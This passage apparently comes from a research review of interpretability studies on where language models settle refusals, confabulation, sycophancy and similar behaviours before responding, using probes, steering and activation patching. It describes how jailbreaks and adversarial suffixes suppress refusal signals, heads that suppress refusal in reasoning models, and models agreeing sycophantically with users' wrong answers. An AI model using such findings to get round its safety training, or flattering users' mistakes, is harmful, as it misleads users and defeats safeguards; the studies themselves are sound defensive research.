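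The two directions also come from different places in the prompt. According to *HARC* (2026), which builds on this work, researchers have read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the template tokens after it. The similarity between the directions varies by layer, and in Llama 3.1 8B they differ most in the late layers. Some of that difference may come from the change in position rather than concept, but position alone would hardly explain why the two vectors affect the model's judgement differently.

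The separation allows mismatches in both directions. Zhao and colleagues found that a model may internally treat an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* proposes that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) create the opposite mismatch by suppressing the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful.

An experiment that Siu and colleagues designed for another purpose bears on the same question. They gave six models a system prompt that told them to respond to everything with "I can't fulfill that request". Harmful and harmless prompts then led to the same refusal, so a difference-of-means direction between them could no longer reflect which prompts the model refused. They then removed the system prompt and added this direction to the activations for harmless instructions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 95% of these instructions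 and Gemma 2 9B refused 83%. Qwen2.5 72B refused only 1%, compared with 63% when the direction came from ordinary prompts.

In some models, a contrast in harmfulness seems to be enough to trigger refusals, while in others the usual direction must contain something more. This is uncertain, because a model that has to refuse everything might still represent which requests it would have refused anyway, and because refusals were counted by looking for stock phrases.

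### Where in the prompt the signal is strongest

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used activation patching to find out which positions matter for refusal. They paired prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" and copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three layers at a time. They then checked whether the model refused to explain how to make a cake.

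In Qwen2.5-3B, patching the tokens before "bomb" had no effect because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Patching "bomb" worked even in the early layers, since this amounts to putting the harmful word into the harmless prompt. Patching the next token, the question mark, had almost no effect in the early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers, after the model had moved information from the harmful word to that position. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

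Hu and colleagues then compared the token after the harmful word with the last token of the prompt, using 160 pairs and two models. In Llama 3.2 3B, patching three layers at the token after the harmful word caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs at best, compared with about 30% at the last token. When they patched six neighbouring tokens at once, patching at the end of the prompt worked slightly better, but the prompts were so short that these six tokens often included the one just after the harmful word.

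The researchers conclude that the model constructs its refusal in the middle of the sentence and that the last token contains a weakened version of the signal. However, the comparison favours early positions. A change just after the harmful word can influence the rest of the prompt and the whole response, while a change at the last token can influence only the response and has to compete with a prompt that is still about a cake. The larger effect at early positions therefore doesn't prove that the model decides earlier. The patch may also carry only the information that the prompt mentions a bomb, which later positions then use to produce a refusal.

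Some patches produced only the beginning of a refusal. The model wrote "I'm", the first word of "I'm sorry", but continued with "happy". Hu and colleagues therefore distinguished positions that only made the words "I'm sorry" more likely from those that led to a full refusal.

Siu and colleagues found another reason for caution at the last token. Their method selects a refusal direction without looking at the model's output. It adds each candidate direction to the model's activations on harmless prompts and measures how closely later activations resemble those for harmful prompts. It also removes the candidate from activations on harmful prompts and measures how closely later activations resemble those for harmless ones. It takes both measurements at the position of the first output token. In Llama 3.1 70B, candidates from four earlier template tokens scored best in the same range of middle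 layers, but scores for candidates from the last token kept rising in later layers.

Siu and colleagues regard these late, high scores as false positives. The last prompt token comes directly before the position where they take the measurement, so a change there can briefly alter the activations without changing whether the model refuses. They therefore exclude last-token candidates from layers deeper than those where the other tokens' scores peak. After this filtering, their method chose the last token in only two of eight models when it used the same kind of intervention as Arditi and colleagues. The best place to find a refusal direction is often a few template tokens before the pre-response position.

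### What survives an attack

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the suffix cannot change the activations at the request's tokens. If those activations already encode that the request is harmful, that information remains whatever suffix follows.

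Hu and colleagues used this fact to build a detector called SALO, which examines the middle layers at every token of the prompt. It flagged 88.3% of suffix attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 85.4% on Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they built a difference-of-means direction from the last token only, and it flagged none of the attacks on Qwen and 0.4% on Llama. They take this as evidence that the attacks suppress refusal at the end of the prompt without erasing the earlier signal.

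But the comparison detector was already weak without the suffix. It flagged only 13.3% of plain harmful requests to the Llama model, which resisted 96.9% of them. With the suffix attached, Qwen still resisted 71.2% of the requests, so the detector missed many prompts on which the attack had failed. Its low scores therefore can't all be due to suppressed refusals.

SALO also learned from prompts labelled "malicious" or "benign", not from a record of which ones the model refused. Its success shows that a request's harmfulness remains detectable during an attack, but not that a decision to refuse does. When a model complies with a request that SALO flags, the information that the request is harmful was present but did not make the model refuse.

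### A path from the harmful word to the refusal

If a model detects harm in the middle of the prompt, that information still has to reach the places where the model produces the refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) traces part of this path through attention heads, the units within a layer that each move information between token positions. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to explain how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items.

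They looked for heads that attend from the last prompt token back to the word that differs, and attend more strongly when that word is harmful. They call these harmful detection heads. They identified refusal heads separately, during the response. They calculated the average difference between activations when the model writes refusals and when it writes helpful answers, then selected the heads whose output points most strongly in the direction of this difference.

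To test whether the detection heads drive the refusal heads, they swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs of a pair and measured the refusal heads' activity. In five of six models, copying the output from the harmless run into the harmful one closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in refusal-head activity. Copying it the other way closed 39.4% to 70.6%. Adding the harmful run's output therefore did more to start the refusal signal than removing it did to stop the signal, presumably because information about the harmful word also travels by other routes. In the sixth model, Llama 3 8B, the two figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%.

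The experiment measures the activity of the refusal heads, not whether the model writes a refusal. In a separate test in the same paper, Chu and colleagues measured the share of safe responses under suffix attacks after doubling the output of the strongest detection heads. The share rose from 72% to 97% in Llama 3, where patching had revealed almost no path from detection to refusal. It rose only from 6% to 8% in Guanaco, where patching the harmless output into the harmful run had closed 31.1% of the gap. The two tests used different prompts, but a strong path between the two groups of heads evidently does not guarantee a strong effect on behaviour.

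### Refusing questions the model cannot answer

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies another kind of refusal, in which a model declines a question because it lacks the information. When a small model doesn't decline such a question, it usually invents an answer, which Kazei calls confabulation. The experiments test whether the choice between refusing and confabulating is present at the pre-response position, and whether steering there can change it.

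Kazei used Google's Gemini to generate 784 test questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 were about events after the training cutoff of the main model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered with greedy decoding and without a chain of thought. It got 235 questions right and 402 wrong, and refused 147, all of them about events after the cutoff. It also graded its own answers, and 87% of its grades matched those of a stronger model with web search.

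Kazei then used a linear probe at the last prompt token to distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and compared it with four baselines that used only features of the text, such as the question's words, length, topic and any year it mentioned. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was right 89.4% of the time and the best baseline 82.0%, a margin of 7.4 percentage points. (Predicting "wrong answer" every time would be right 73.2% of the time.) The margin was 9.6 points when Kazei used only questions about events after the cutoff, which made it harder to separate the two groups by date.

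The margin was larger in Gemma 2 2B, at 16.3 points. In Llama 3.2 3B it was only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. But Llama refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly, so knowing that a question was about a recent event was nearly enough to predict a refusal. On two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the best baseline by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

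These margins show that the activations contain information about refusal that simple features of the text do not provide. The size of the margins is somewhat uncertain, because the probe's score comes from the best of 29 layers and the result depends on the grader. With the stricter grades from the stronger model, the probe's lead over the word-frequency baseline in Qwen fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

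Kazei also passed the probe's direction through Qwen's output layer, and the top ten words were all versions of "as". Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe could therefore predict refusals by detecting the first word the model was about to write.

### The same opening with a different ending

To test causation, Kazei added the probe's direction once, at the last prompt token, and let the model write its response without further steering. The test used 30 questions the model had originally answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The strength of each push is a multiple of the activation's typical length, and positive values push towards refusal.

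| Original outcome | Result measured | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | opens like a refusal | 0% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | is a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answer | opens like a refusal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
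| Correct answer | is still correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

At the highest steering strength, every response to a question from the first group opened like a refusal, but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. One question asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*. The correct answer is Jacques Audiard. Without steering, the model named Luis Llosa. With steering, it began with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

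After the strongest push, all the responses to questions originally answered correctly opened like refusals, but about half still contained the right answer. Pushing the other way turned 77% of the original refusals into wrong answers. Preventing the usual opening was therefore more effective at stopping refusals than producing it was at causing them.

Kazei then left the activations alone and forced the model to begin with "As". On the same 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, 37% of the responses became refusals. Forcing it to begin with "No" turned 27% of the responses into refusals and made two answers correct. The refusal rate was about one in three whether Kazei changed the activation or supplied the first word. The comparison is rough because with so few questions, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with true rates from about 15% to 49%.

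Two other directions gave similar results. One came from a sparse autoencoder, and Kazei optimised the other to make refusal openings more likely. These directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart from each other and from the probe's direction, yet each turned about 30% of the wrong answers into refusals at its most effective strengths. Random directions of the same length turned at most 13% into refusals at strengths up to 0.9.

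Kazei describes this agreement as consistent with the whole effect passing through the first token. In Qwen, the effect had to pass through that token, because Kazei added the vector after the last layer, where it can change only the next token, as when Wu and colleagues steered tool names at the last layer. Under greedy decoding, two pushes that lead to the same first word must therefore lead to the same response, and so must forcing that word. The small differences between the rates come from differences in the first word.

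In about two thirds of cases, the model went on to write an answer despite that opening word. It had processed the whole question, and its activations below the final output were unchanged. The direction that Kazei changed did not determine those answers. The cause could be in earlier layers at the pre-response position, at other positions in the prompt, or in the text that the model went on to write. Kazei leaves steering in Qwen's earlier layers to future work.

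Gemma 2 2B offers a partial test. Kazei steered it at layer 19, so later tokens could attend to the effects of the change in the layers above. With a push about six times the activation's typical length, all 30 responses opened like refusals and 87% were refusals. This suggests that steering in earlier layers can influence more than the opening. But an equally strong push in the opposite direction also turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals, and some of the text was garbled, so part of the effect came from disruption. With pushes shorter than the activation, 30% to 40% of wrong answers became refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

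### Choosing an opening and settling a response

The probability of a refusal depends on the opening and on what follows it:

P(refusal) = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

*q* is the probability that the response opens like a refusal, *r* is the probability that such an opening continues into an actual refusal, and *s* is the probability that the model refuses after some other opening. In Qwen, a push of 0.9 raised *q* to 0.97 on the questions the model had answered wrongly, but the refusal rate rose only to 0.30, so *r* was at most about 0.31. On the questions it had refused without steering, both *q* and *r* were 1.

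The same opening therefore led to a refusal on some questions and to an answer on others. A probe that detects the upcoming first word measures *q*, but it can still predict refusals very well on ordinary prompts, where refusal openings and refusals usually occur together. Steering reveals the difference between the two because it produces the opening on questions where the model would not have used it.

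Even without steering, a response can open like a refusal and then give an answer. Llama 3.2 3B answered 12 of Kazei's test questions wrongly, and all 12 responses began with phrases such as "I'm not aware of", then continued with "However, I can tell you that" and an invented answer. A study that classified responses by their first words would have counted all 12 as refusals.

This affects how to interpret the earlier results, because Arditi and colleagues detected refusals from stock phrases, and Hu and colleagues measured the probability of "I'm sorry" before checking for full refusals. A direction that makes such phrases more likely may affect only the opening, and the rest may follow because the model tends to continue its own text consistently. Kazei cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so the opening may largely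 determine what follows in refusals of harmful requests too.

How far the opening determines whether a model refuses probably depends on the kind of refusal. After "Sorry", a model will usually decline, as in the example by Zhu and Zhu, where steering only the start of the response was enough for a complete refusal. But "As of 2024" can introduce either an apology or a fact. Kazei did not test whether declining unanswerable questions and refusing harmful requests share the same direction, so the one-in-three rate should not be applied to harmful requests. The same control would be easy to run on them, however. A researcher can force the opening that a steering vector produces, without changing any activations, and count how many responses end in a refusal. Only a higher refusal rate under steering would be evidence that the vector does more than choose the opening.

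### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

A reasoning model can also abandon a refusal during its chain of thought. The resampling experiments showed that different chains for the same request can lead to refusal or compliance. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to track the refusal signal token by token in such models. In many poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the final response, a drop they call the refusal cliff.

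The score alone could be misleading, because the tokens that close the reasoning belong to a fixed template, and a probe may behave differently there than in ordinary text. But the researchers also found a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal, and switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10%. So at least part of the drop reflects computation that affects what the model writes. In these models, a strong refusal signal before the first word, or even near the end of the reasoning, does not guarantee that the model will refuse in its final response.

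## Patching experiments and what they show about causes

In most of the steering studies, researchers applied the vector throughout the response, so the results don't show where it had its effect. Activation patching can be more precise, because a researcher can replace the state at only the pre-response position and then let the model write its response without further interference.

Few experiments do exactly this. A patch supports the claim that a behaviour is causally fixed at the pre-response position only if it meets three requirements:

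- It changes that position alone, and only while the model processes the prompt.
- It changes behaviour many tokens later, such as the answer at the end of the reasoning.
- The outcome follows the donor. A donor run that led to a refusal produces a refusal, and one that led to an answer produces an answer.

Patching code can easily alter activations at the wrong time. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects instruction following, the code ran at every step of generation but altered activations only during the pass over the prompt. Without that restriction, it would have copied the saved prompt activations onto every token the model wrote. The researchers then discarded the reasoning and checked only whether the final answer followed the instruction.

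It matters whether a patch also changes behaviour after the next token, because success on the next token can be trivial. For example, copying the last layer's whole state at the last position always transfers the donor's next token.

The patched run's outcome has to match the donor run's, because a patch that merely damages the model can also turn a yes into a no. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) guards against this by copying activations in both directions between runs with correct and hallucinated answers. It also uses donors from other wrong runs and from correct runs on unrelated prompts. However, its main donors and recipients share a prompt, so their states before the response are identical, and patching between them can only test positions after the two runs diverge.

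### Sufficient, necessary and mediating states

Suppose a model calls a tool in 10% of runs on the recipient prompt and 90% of runs on the donor prompt. If copying only the pre-response activation from the donor run raises the recipient's rate to 30%, the indirect effect is 20 of the 80 percentage points between the two prompts. The activation mediates part of the prompt's effect, but it is not sufficient to produce the donor's behaviour, so it would be wrong to say that the behaviour is fixed at that point. A rate of 88% after the patch would justify saying so.

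If the model still calls a tool 90% of the time after the reverse patch, the activation is not necessary either.

A state can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, as when a signal at either of two positions is enough to trigger a refusal. If the model refuses only when both positions contain the signal, the signal at each position is necessary but not sufficient.

### Measuring whether the outcome follows the donor

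*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) studied how telling a model that it loves a certain number changes which animal it names as its favourite. The system prompt named a three-digit number, the user asked for the model's favourite animal, and the model had to continue a reply that began "My favorite animal is the". Velmurugan copied the state at the last token from one number's prompt into another's, at five depths in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Velmurugan tested 128 pairs of numbers, copying in both directions.

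The score for each of 18 animals was its logit minus the average logit of the others. Velmurugan then fitted a regression for each animal:

patched score = α + β × donor score + γ × recipient score

If the inserted state fully determines the model's behaviour, β is 1 and γ is 0, and if the patch has no effect, β is 0 and γ is 1. The table shows the averages over the animals.

| Depth of the patch | β (donor), 8B | γ (recipient), 8B | β (donor), 70B | γ (recipient), 70B |
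|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

Any model would start near 0 and end near 1 in the donor columns. The last token is the same word in both prompts, so there is nothing to transfer before the first layer, and the state after the last layer completely determines the next token. The columns are informative because they show the depth at which the donor comes to determine the answer. Halfway through the network, the larger model's answer already depended mostly on the state at the last token, while the smaller model's answer hardly depended on it. Velmurugan also used each model's own output layer to read the animal scores directly from the intermediate states, and found no clear difference between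 the two models.

The regression replaced an earlier analysis that compared differences from the recipient's score. That analysis failed a test with shuffled donors because the recipient's score appeared on both sides of the comparison. For example, if a patch transferred the donor's score perfectly, and the scores for different numbers were unrelated and equally variable, a randomly chosen number that had no part in the run would still get a slope of 0.5. The regression has separate terms for donor and recipient, and it gave shuffled donors coefficients near zero.

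The experiment patches a single position and shows that the outcome then matches the donor run, but it tests only the next token of a reply that had already begun. Velmurugan adds that the result shows the state can control the answer but doesn't show that it is necessary.

### How a user's opinion reaches the last token

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used patching to remove a behaviour. They gave models multiple-choice science questions with and without a sentence in which the user endorsed a wrong option. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it, so the rate of sycophantic answers (those that agree with the user's mistake) in this set was 100%. A wrong opinion could flip Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 32.8% of all the questions that the model could answer reliably.

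The researchers then ran the prompt that included the opinion, but replaced the output of selected attention heads at the last token with their output from the prompt without the opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing four heads reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The opinion therefore influenced most of these answers through a small part of the computation at the last token. In the other two models, from the Mistral and Gemma families, the opinion's influence was spread over more heads.

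To find out what these heads contribute, Chen and colleagues made a third version of each prompt, which left out the opinion and swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. Copying the whole last-token state from the original prompt into this version had almost no effect before layer 17, which suggests that the model retrieves its answer from that layer onwards. Copying the same state into the prompt with the opinion began to restore the correct answer around layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the answer does.

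At that stage, the heads seem to carry a reference to the option the user prefers rather than the answer itself. In a test with trivia questions, the researchers copied a head's output into a run on an unrelated question. Copying from the heads that carry opinions raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying from the heads that retrieve answers. So a state at the last prompt token can strongly affect the answer when it contains information about what the user said but not yet a decision. Here too, the researchers measured the effect on the next token, because the prompt ended just before the letter of the answer.

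Chen and colleagues also set the output of individual heads to zero. This raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, but lowered it by up to six points on ordinary prompts, presumably because the heads also have other functions.

### Rhymes chosen several words in advance

In a rhyming couplet, the first line determines which words can end the second line, several tokens later. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, gave 23 models a first line and steered them towards a different rhyme by adding a difference-of-means vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it.

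Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. But the second line has to rhyme with that word, so this intervention may work like an edit to the prompt. Steering at the newline, which is the pre-response position, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that these lines lead up to the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word from the intended rhyme family about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

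*Where's the Plan?* used patching to test whether the model's state at the newline affects the rhyme. It used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". In Gemma 3 27B, copying the newline's state at layer 33 from one line to the other made 63% of the completions rhyme with the last word of the line it was copied from. The uncertainty is large (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs. Patching the last word itself changed the rhyme in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the newline became more effective.

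In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, probes could decode the rhyme at the newline, but patching that position had almost no effect at any layer. Even with the newline's state replaced in all layers at once, only 1% of Qwen's completions and 2% of Llama's followed the donor, compared with 67% of Gemma 3 27B's. These two models apparently look back at the rhyme word whenever they need it.

The result for Gemma 3 27B comes close to meeting all three requirements, because a patch at one position changed a word several tokens later in the direction of the donor. The newline was not the last prompt token, since the prompts also contained the first three words of the second line. Because those words were already fixed, the patch can't have worked by changing the opening of the line. But more than a third of the completions did not follow the donor, and the newline may hold only the sound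 that the next line has to match, with no particular word chosen yet.

### When decodable information does not control the outcome

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) could identify a model's task from its activation at a single position, but could not change the task by replacing that activation. Their prompts contained five worked examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new word. In Llama 3.2 3B, a simple classifier could identify which of eight tasks the examples showed with 100% accuracy from the last token of the examples, and with up to 83% accuracy from the first token of the new word. When the activation at either position was replaced with the average activation for another task, the model never switched to that task, whichever of the 28 layers was changed.

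Replacing many positions together sometimes worked. When the researchers replaced the answer tokens of all five examples at layer 8, in 94% of cases the model capitalised words instead of repeating them. But most tasks could not be swapped this way. The success rate averaged 16.7% over all 56 combinations of tasks, and only seven combinations reached 50%.

Setting the last token of the examples to zero did not affect accuracy, presumably because the other examples were enough to identify the task. That position is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. Cheng and Zhang call the first token of the new word necessary, because adding noise there reduced accuracy by 53% to 100% in the first half of the network. But this token is part of the word the model has to transform, so the noise may have destroyed the word rather than the information about the task. Inserting an average over several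 prompts may also have erased the word, which would make a correct answer to either task impossible.

Neither position was the last token of the prompt. The study shows that perfect decodability at one position doesn't guarantee control, but it doesn't show that a patch at the pre-response position would fail.

Tiwari and colleagues intervened at the last prompt token. Removing the components that a truth probe weighted most heavily changed few of the model's answers, and removing components that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's output. Erasing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers, so the direction has a causal effect but is not necessary for most answers.

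The researchers came close to this figure with far fewer components by also considering how strongly each one activated. Removing 16 components chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers. A probe can therefore help find the causes of a behaviour, even if its weights alone are a poor guide.

In a test on 800 statements, the model was told to answer deceptively. Removing 16 components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal made the model less likely to answer "true", whatever the facts were, but did not make it honest.

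A direction can also affect behaviour without being the origin of the preference. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B two documents that supported different answers to a question, and looked for a direction that showed which document the model would follow. The best direction, at layer 13, separated the two choices with an AUC of 0.994, but only when read at the answer tokens. Probes at the end of the prompt were much weaker.

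Steering along this direction changed which document the model followed. It followed the second document in 51.5% of cases without steering, 74.7% when steered towards that document and 32.2% when steered away from it. The researchers steered the last 32 prompt tokens as well as tokens around the start of the answer, so the result does not show the effect of steering at the pre-response position alone.

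Assefa and Cho then examined 30 questions layer by layer. A preference for the first token of one answer typically appeared around layer 4 or 5, while the signal from a small group of neurons that feed the direction appeared around layer 11. They conclude that this later signal reflects a preference that already exists. Steering can still work there, because changing any link in a causal chain can change the outcome.

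Whether the model would tell the user about the conflict was easiest to predict just before the response began, with an AUC of 0.77 for any mention of the conflict and 0.86 for answers that mentioned it without taking a side. In 109 cases where the model had not mentioned the conflict although the prompt asked it to, steering the last prompt token and the first 12 response tokens produced a mention in up to 29. Adding a second direction raised this to 46. In this model, part of the response's style can therefore be predicted before the first word, although the choice of document cannot.

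### Scoring the whole response

Most patching experiments measure the effect on one token, because this takes little compute and gives a clear result. But a single token isn't enough to tell whether a response is in verse or a review is too kind. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduces generative causal mediation, a method that measures a patch's effect on the probability of entire responses.

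The researchers start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", and let the model answer both. They then run the original prompt with one attention head patched from the contrasting prompt, and calculate how probable each of the two saved responses has become:

effect = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

Both probabilities are for the original prompt with the patch in place. Suppose the prose response has a log-probability of −40 without a patch and the verse response −90, so the difference is −50. If patching a head changes these values to −45 and −75, the difference is −30, and the patch moved the model 20 units towards verse. The formula leaves out the unpatched difference, which is the same for every head and so doesn't affect the ranking. The researchers repeat the calculation for all heads, average over 50 pairs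 of prompts, and steer the heads with the largest effects.

The paper tests choosing attention heads by patching on refusals, sycophancy and verse, and compares it with choosing heads by the accuracy of linear probes. In Qwen-14B, with difference-of-means steering, heads chosen by patching produced the intended refusals in 46% of cases on average, compared with 20% for heads chosen by probes and 25% for random ones. For reducing sycophancy, the figures were 78%, 66% and 64%, in the same order. There were exceptions to this advantage, although the paper describes it as consistent. With a different steering method, heads chosen by probes produced verse in 45% of cases, compared with 20% for those chosen by patching. Heads chosen by probes were also slightly better at inducing refusals in OLMo-13B under two of the three steering methods.

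The method ranks attention heads, not positions, so these results do not show when the model decides to write verse. But a researcher could patch only the last prompt token and use the same score to measure the effect on the later response, without relying on stock phrases.

Such a test would need one more precaution. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log P(response) = Σ log P(token *t* | prompt, tokens before *t*)

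When the model scores the tenth line of a poem, the first nine are already in its context, so it predicts more verse with or without the patch. Most of the measured effect may therefore come from the opening. Splitting the summed effect into the opening and the remainder tests whether the patch still affects later tokens once the opening is fixed.

### How patching one direction can mislead

Researchers sometimes copy only an activation's component along one direction, such as a probe's direction, instead of the whole activation. This can make a part of the network that has no role in the behaviour look like a cause of it. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024 in work that Velmurugan cites.

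A two-dimensional example shows how it works. Suppose a model should output 1 for some prompts and −1 for others, and call the correct value *x*. The activation under study has two coordinates, (*a*, *b*). The first always equals *x*, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real prompts, although later layers would respond to it if it changed. The model's output is

output = *x* + 2*b*

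where *x* reaches the output by another route. Since *b* is always 0, this activation contributes nothing in ordinary runs.

A recipient with *x* = 1 has activation (1, 0), and a donor with *x* = −1 has activation (−1, 0). Copying the donor's whole activation into the recipient changes *a* but leaves *b* at 0, so the output remains 1. This correctly indicates that the activation is not involved.

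Now copy only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. This component is 1/√2 in the recipient and −1/√2 in the donor, so the patch has to lower it by √2:

(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the donor's answer. One coordinate differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The patch has used it to set a second coordinate, which does affect the output but normally stays constant. The output therefore follows the donor perfectly, even though the model never uses this activation to produce its answer.

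To check a result from patching a single direction, researchers can also copy the whole activation. If only the single-direction patch changes the behaviour, the apparent cause may be an illusion, and they should check whether the patched activation has values that occur in real runs. But a failed whole-activation patch does not prove an illusion, because the full activation may also carry other information from the donor that counteracts the effect.

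Velmurugan copied whole states, which avoids this problem. But a whole state from a real prompt is still placed among activations from another prompt, and that combination may never occur naturally.

### Why a failed patch does not show absence

A patch at the pre-response position can fail even if the model has already determined the outcome. The most direct reason is that the model may store the result elsewhere, as happened with the intermediate values in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

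The information may also be spread over several positions. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) used learned prefixes, which are artificial vectors placed before the prompt, to change models' answers about logical arguments. The researchers then tried to restore the original answers by copying activations from runs without the prefix. At layer 35 of 40 in a Qwen3.6 model, copying activations at the last token restored only 5% of the effect, and copying those at the argument's tokens restored none. Copying those at all the prompt tokens restored 80%. But these tokens also included the instructions and the explanation of the answer labels, which the researchers did not patch separately, so the information could be in one of those parts rather than spread over the whole prompt.

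Backups can similarly hide a cause, because when one component fails to provide a piece of information, the model may get it from another. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that models recall facts this way. In Gemma 3 27B's rhymes, patching any single attention head at the newline had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the top three together. Patching the top five together made 46% of completions follow the donor, an effect that testing only single heads would have missed.

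Even if a position matters, the rest of the recipient prompt can counteract its influence. Maar and colleagues suggest this is why steering the newline was slightly less effective than steering the rhyme word. Information from the original word can reach later tokens directly, without passing through the newline.

A patch can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. If the layer is too early, the relevant information may not have reached the position yet. If it is too late, later tokens can still read the recipient's information from lower layers at the same position. Patching all layers at once rules out this explanation, so the failure at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B is more convincing than a failure at one layer would be.

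A wider patch can overcome several of these problems, but it also makes success less informative. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream at only one position because patching it at every position would reveal nothing. Copying the donor's residual stream at all prompt positions in one layer replaces everything that the layers above receive from the prompt, so the model will compute the donor's next token whether or not it had decided anything. For a useful test between these extremes, the researcher can start with the pre-response position, add other positions in groups, and record which group first makes the outcome follow the donor.

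## When a probe reads the question or the next word

Most evidence for early decisions comes from probes, because they are much easier to run than patching experiments. But a probe at the pre-response position can score well even if the model has decided nothing. It may rely on features of the question, such as its topic or length, that correlate with one outcome. It may also detect the word the model is about to write, which is weak evidence of how the response will end.

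### Text-only baselines

To test the first explanation, researchers train a second classifier on the same examples and labels, but give it only the prompt's text. The simplest of these text-only baselines uses a single number, such as the prompt's length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a model's first attempt at a coding task would pass, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The paper also reports a probe trained on activations after subtracting everything that a linear function of prompt length can predict. This removes the linear effect of length, but the probe could still use the task's topic and vocabulary.

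A stronger baseline uses word counts, which researchers usually weight so that rare words count for more than common ones (TF-IDF). Adding short sequences of words or letters captures phrases and word endings. A further improvement is to use sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They can represent a topic even when the wording is new. The strongest baselines are language models fine-tuned to predict the label from the text.

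The text of a question predicts a model's success better on some tasks than on others. *HARISSA* (2026) trained a small language model to predict from the question alone whether another model would answer correctly. Its AUC was 0.74 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. Apparently the difficulty of a reasoning problem shows in its wording, but a medical question gives little sign of whether a model can recall the fact needed to answer it.

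A single feature of the question can be enough for a probe to score well. Kazei trained a probe to tell questions about events after the model's training cutoff from questions about older events, and it was right 98.2% of the time. But nearly every question about recent events named a year, and classifiers that used only the text were right 94.0% to 95.2% of the time. Similarly, if a test set contains only famous old facts and recent events, "the model will answer correctly" is almost the same label as "the question is about the past". Kazei therefore added obscure questions about the past, two thirds of which the model got wrong.

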